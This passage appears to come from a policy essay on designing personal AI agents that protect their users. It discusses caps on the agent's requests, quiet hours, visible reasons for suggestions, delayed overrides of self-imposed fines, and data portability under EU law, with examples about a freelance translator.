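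**Caps on requests.** A cap could limit how often an agent makes requests of its user. Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn tested a similar limit on email in *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015). They asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. People reported less stress in the week with the limit. Participants had to enforce the limit themselves, but software could do this for them. The study lasted only two weeks and concerned ordinary email, not requests from an agent.

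A cap on the agent's daily questions helps the user only if the agent also starts less work. If it generates 16 questions a day and may ask ten, a backlog of 30 questions she hasn't seen will build up over a five-day week. A better rule would stop the agent from contacting new publishers while it has unanswered questions about those it has already contacted, although she would then miss out on some jobs.

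**Rest periods.** Short breaks have better evidence. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) combined 22 samples of people who took breaks of ten minutes or less. The breaks reduced fatigue by about 0.35 standard deviations and had no clear effect on performance overall. The tasks were mostly short, and nobody seems to have tested an agent that goes quiet every evening. A provider could make the agent go quiet by default for eleven hours a day, the same daily rest that EU employees get. The user would still need to let some messages through, such as one from her child's school.

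**Visible reasons.** An agent could attach a reason to each request, such as "I suggest moving lunch because you are 300 words behind your daily target." The user can then object to the target as well as the suggestion. Programmers found interruptions less of a problem when Pu and colleagues' assistant showed what it was doing. But labels did little to reduce steering in the experiment with sponsored books, so seeing an influence doesn't necessarily make people resist it. An explanation the model writes afterwards may also leave out what led to the suggestion, so a record of which rule or target triggered it would be more reliable.

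Letting the user override the agent without penalty ends role reversal at once, but it can also make a commitment useless. If the translator agrees to a 20-euro fine because she tends to give up too early, she will probably cancel it at four o'clock.

A delay is a compromise. If an easier rule takes effect after *d* days and the fine is *f* euros a day, then once she has changed her mind the old rule can cost her at most

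*d* × *f* euros

With Beeminder's seven-day wait, the fines would total 140 euros if they applied every day, compared with 20 euros if the change took effect the next morning. One night is long enough for a bad afternoon to pass, though perhaps not a bad week. No published trial seems to have compared delays of different lengths. A user with a migraine needs an exception that works immediately.

Users may also need a safeguard when they make a rule stricter, since many of the Filipino savers defaulted as soon as they made their plans binding. A provider could let users cancel a new fine or lock without charge during its first two weeks. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases.

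**Portable data.** If exporting the agent's memory cut the translator's cost of leaving from 1,200 euros to 300, then over two years she would tolerate an agent that was at most 12.50 euros a month worse than its best rival, down from 50 euros. She would also have less reason to hide her output from the agent.

The GDPR gives her part of this. She can get a machine-readable copy of the data she provided, which European regulators interpret to include data she generated by using the service, such as her word counts. They exclude what the company inferred about her, such as that she works best before noon or gives in when a client is curt. The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a clearer right to their ratings and reviews, which they can have a platform send directly to another company.

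The export would contain years of letters from her clients and friends, who never agreed to share them with a second company. It might also contain her target, and then the new agent could message her at half past eight on its first morning.
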